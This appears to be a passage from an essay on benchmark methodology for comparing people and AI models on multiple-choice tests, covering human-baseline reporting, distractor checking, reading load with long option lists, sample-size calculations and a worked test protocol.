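A human score depends on the conditions of the test as much as a model's does. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the papers that introduced 101 benchmarks with questions about images. Only 49 of the papers included a human baseline, and 28 of those did not report how many people took part. One paper stated a time limit.

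Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They asked 153 people questions about images, varying whether people saw the image for 0.08 seconds or as long as they liked, and whether they read the question before or after the image. With two options per question, average accuracy ranged from 67% in the hardest combination to 81% in the easiest. On one benchmark, the conditions changed accuracy by 24 points. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people who had glimpsed the image, but only six beat those who had read the question first and taken their time.

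Some of the questions had originally offered up to five options. When Kang and colleagues restored those options, people's scores fell by 16 to 21 points, mostly because they made fewer lucky guesses. In the easiest condition, accuracy fell from 74% to 58%, but after the correction for guessing it fell only from 47% to about 44%.

Even the easiest condition may have underestimated people. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, people scored 61% at best, but the benchmark's own paper reports 99%. The two tests differed in format and number of questions. Kang and colleagues also note that some details may have been too small to see on the screen, and people could not zoom in. A list of a hundred options could cause a similar problem if people have to keep scrolling back and forth to read it.

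Tests without images have had the same problem for years. SuperGLUE is a set of ten language tasks from 2019 on which models soon overtook the human baseline. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found that its baselines came from very different procedures. One task averaged individual scores, while most took a majority vote. Reported pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. On most tasks, models answered every question while people answered only a sample, as small as 3% in one case.

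A majority vote usually scores higher than the average voter, and the best person in a group scores higher still. All three figures can be useful, but each should be compared with the same figure for models. A vote of five people should be compared with a vote of five models, or of five attempts by one model, and the best of twelve people with the best of twelve models. The highest of twelve scores is partly luck, so the tester should choose the best person and the best model on one half of the items and score them on the other half.

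A reporting standard called STREAM covers most of what a reader needs to know. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but its section on human baselines would suit almost any test. At a minimum, it asks for:

- the number of people and their qualifications
- their scores
- how much time they had
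- what resources they could use, such as the internet.

For full credit under STREAM, a report must also state how the testers recruited people, what motivated them to do well, how long they spent on a typical question, how uncertain the scores are, and how the human test differed from the model's. These rules cover only reporting, so a test with three tired volunteers could meet them all if the report described it honestly.

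### Settling the key

In the BenchMarker audit by Balepur and colleagues, an automatic judge flagged 10% of MMLU questions as having a distractor that was correct. It flagged 22% of questions in MMLU-Pro, which has longer lists of options. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The marked answer is "zero", but a language model had added "does not change" as a distractor.

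Experts who did not write the item should therefore check every distractor. Crowd workers are a poor substitute. Balepur and colleagues chose not to use them to judge items because an earlier study found that crowd workers disagreed with experts 25% of the time.

A hundred-option item leaves very little room for error. If the experts miss one defensible distractor for every thousand distractors they check, about 9% of hundred-option items will contain one. To keep that share below 5%, they could miss no more than about one in 1,900.

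No realistic check is that reliable, so the experts need to review the distractors again after the test. They can concentrate on the ones that people or models chose, since a defensible distractor mainly lowers a score when somebody picks it. The experts should not know who chose each distractor, because they might be more generous to a colleague's answer than to a model's. If they accept a distractor as equally good, every person or model that picked it should get credit.

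It also helps to have solvers type an answer before they see the options and choose one. If the typed answer is right and the choice is wrong, a distractor probably caused the switch. If the typed answer is wrong and the choice is right, the list helped the solver recognize the right answer, rule out the others or guess.

Having to answer before seeing the options could change how people and models choose, so only half of each group should do it. The method also works only for stems that make sense without their options, which excludes items such as the one about the woman at the piano.

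### How much can people read?

Suppose each item has 100 endings of 30 words, or 3,000 words in total. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 12.5 minutes to read them once. A hundred such items take about 21 hours, not counting time to think. With four endings per item, they take 50 minutes.

Few people will read carefully for 21 hours, and a model doesn't get tired. Some people will stop reading at the first ending that sounds right, and by the end of the day they may do so on most items, in which case the test would measure stamina.

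Shorter options help most. With five words per option, as in a list of diseases or species, a hundred items take about three and a half hours. Breaks help too, and Kang and colleagues split their 240 short questions into eight blocks of 30. With long lists, the tester should also record whether people scrolled to the end, because a wrong choice may reflect unread options rather than poor judgement.

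The remaining option is to share the items among more people. Answers from one person are not independent, because a strong reader will do well on most of their items and a weak reader will do badly on most of theirs. The result is therefore less precise than the total number of answers suggests.

Suppose people average 80%, and their true scores vary with a standard deviation of ten points. If 45 people answer 20 items each, their 900 answers are only as informative as about 410 independent ones. If 180 people answer five items each, their 900 answers are as informative as about 720. So it is better to recruit many people for short sessions than a few for long ones.

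### How many items?

Suppose people really score 80% and a model 85%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If the two sides answer different items, the number each side needs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.85\times0.15+0.80\times0.20)}{0.05^2} \approx 900.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With only 100 items a side, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points. (SimpleBench's 225 human answers left a margin of about five points either way on the human score alone.)

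Giving both sides the same items reduces the number, because an unusually hard set then lowers both scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference between two solvers as

$$SE = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their scores on individual items. If $r$ is 0.5, the test needs about 450 items instead of 900. If $r$ is 0.3, it needs about 630. People and models may find different items hard, so it would be unwise to count on the lower figure.

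Miller also warns against treating related questions as independent. In one reading test with many questions on each passage, accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error. The same warning applies to a stem that appears with 4, 10 and 100 options, because those are three versions of one item.

Models can easily attempt each item several times, which reduces noise in their scores. In Miller's example, where a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, averaging four attempts per item halves the variance of the score compared with a single attempt. Extra attempts can remove at most two-thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of items.

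Even large tests can fail to separate close competitors. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, used the same 5% and 80% targets to compare models ranked next to each other in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions. The test could not separate four of the nine pairs, or six after accounting for the similarity between questions on the same subject.

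### A worked protocol

The requirements fit together in a test like this one:

1. Write 900 new stems in one field, such as medicine. Each should make sense without its options, and the options should be about five words long.
2. For each stem, choose 99 distractors at random, 99 that fool a pilot group of models and 99 that fool a pilot group of people. Draw lists of 4, 10 and 100 options from each set. This gives nine versions of every item.
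3. Recruit one group of experts and one of educated non-experts. Nobody sees the same stem twice, and across each group every version gets one answer.
4. Test several models, including some from the pilot and some from companies that had no model in it. Each model answers every version several times, with the options in a new order.
5. Before the test, publish which comparison will decide the main question. With nine versions and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 37%.
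6. Have independent experts judge the distractors that anybody picked, without knowing who picked them.

At 240 words a minute, each group would spend about 107 hours reading options. If the options were 30 words long, this would take 640 hours. Reading the stems and thinking might double the 107 hours, so each group would need about 110 people for two hours each. Each person would answer about 74 items, or about eight of each version.

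Sharing the items among people makes the scores less precise, but testing people and models on the same items gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. With the earlier ten-point spread and a correlation of 0.3, the two effects nearly cancel, and the test needs about 850 stems.

Checking the distractors might take more work than testing people. Three sets of 99 distractors for each of 900 stems make about 267,000, which would take one expert about 370 hours at five seconds each. If all the options came from one list of a few hundred diseases, the expert could go through that list once per stem, marking the diseases that a doctor could defend as the answer, and use those marks for all three sets.

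Here is how to read the main patterns that could come out of such a test:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| One side leads on all three sets, at every length | It is better at choosing the best answer in this field |
| The sides tie on random distractors, and each loses on the set aimed at it | They are about equally good but have different traps |
| Both sides do badly on both selected sets | People and models share many traps, or many distractors are defensible |
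| The sides tie at four options but not at a hundred | Their mistakes are spread differently across items, or one side handles long lists badly |
| Experts keep their scores at a hundred options, while non-experts lose theirs | Knowing the subject protects people from long lists |
| Typed answers are right but final choices are wrong | The distractors are changing solvers' minds |

If a model falls behind only on long lists, the tester can check whether it misses the correct answer more often when it is near the bottom, and whether the model recovers in the open version of the test, where it may sort the options into groups. If so, the model can compare the options but has trouble with long lists. If not, the added distractors are probably misleading it.

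Comparing the sizes of the losses can also mislead. Suppose models lose 30 points on the set aimed at models, and people lose only 10 on the set aimed at people. This would not necessarily mean that people are harder to fool. Models tend to share their mistakes, so traps found by testing a pilot group of models will probably work on other models too. If people's mistakes are more varied, traps found by testing one group of people will work less well on the next, even if each person is vulnerable to as many traps as each model.
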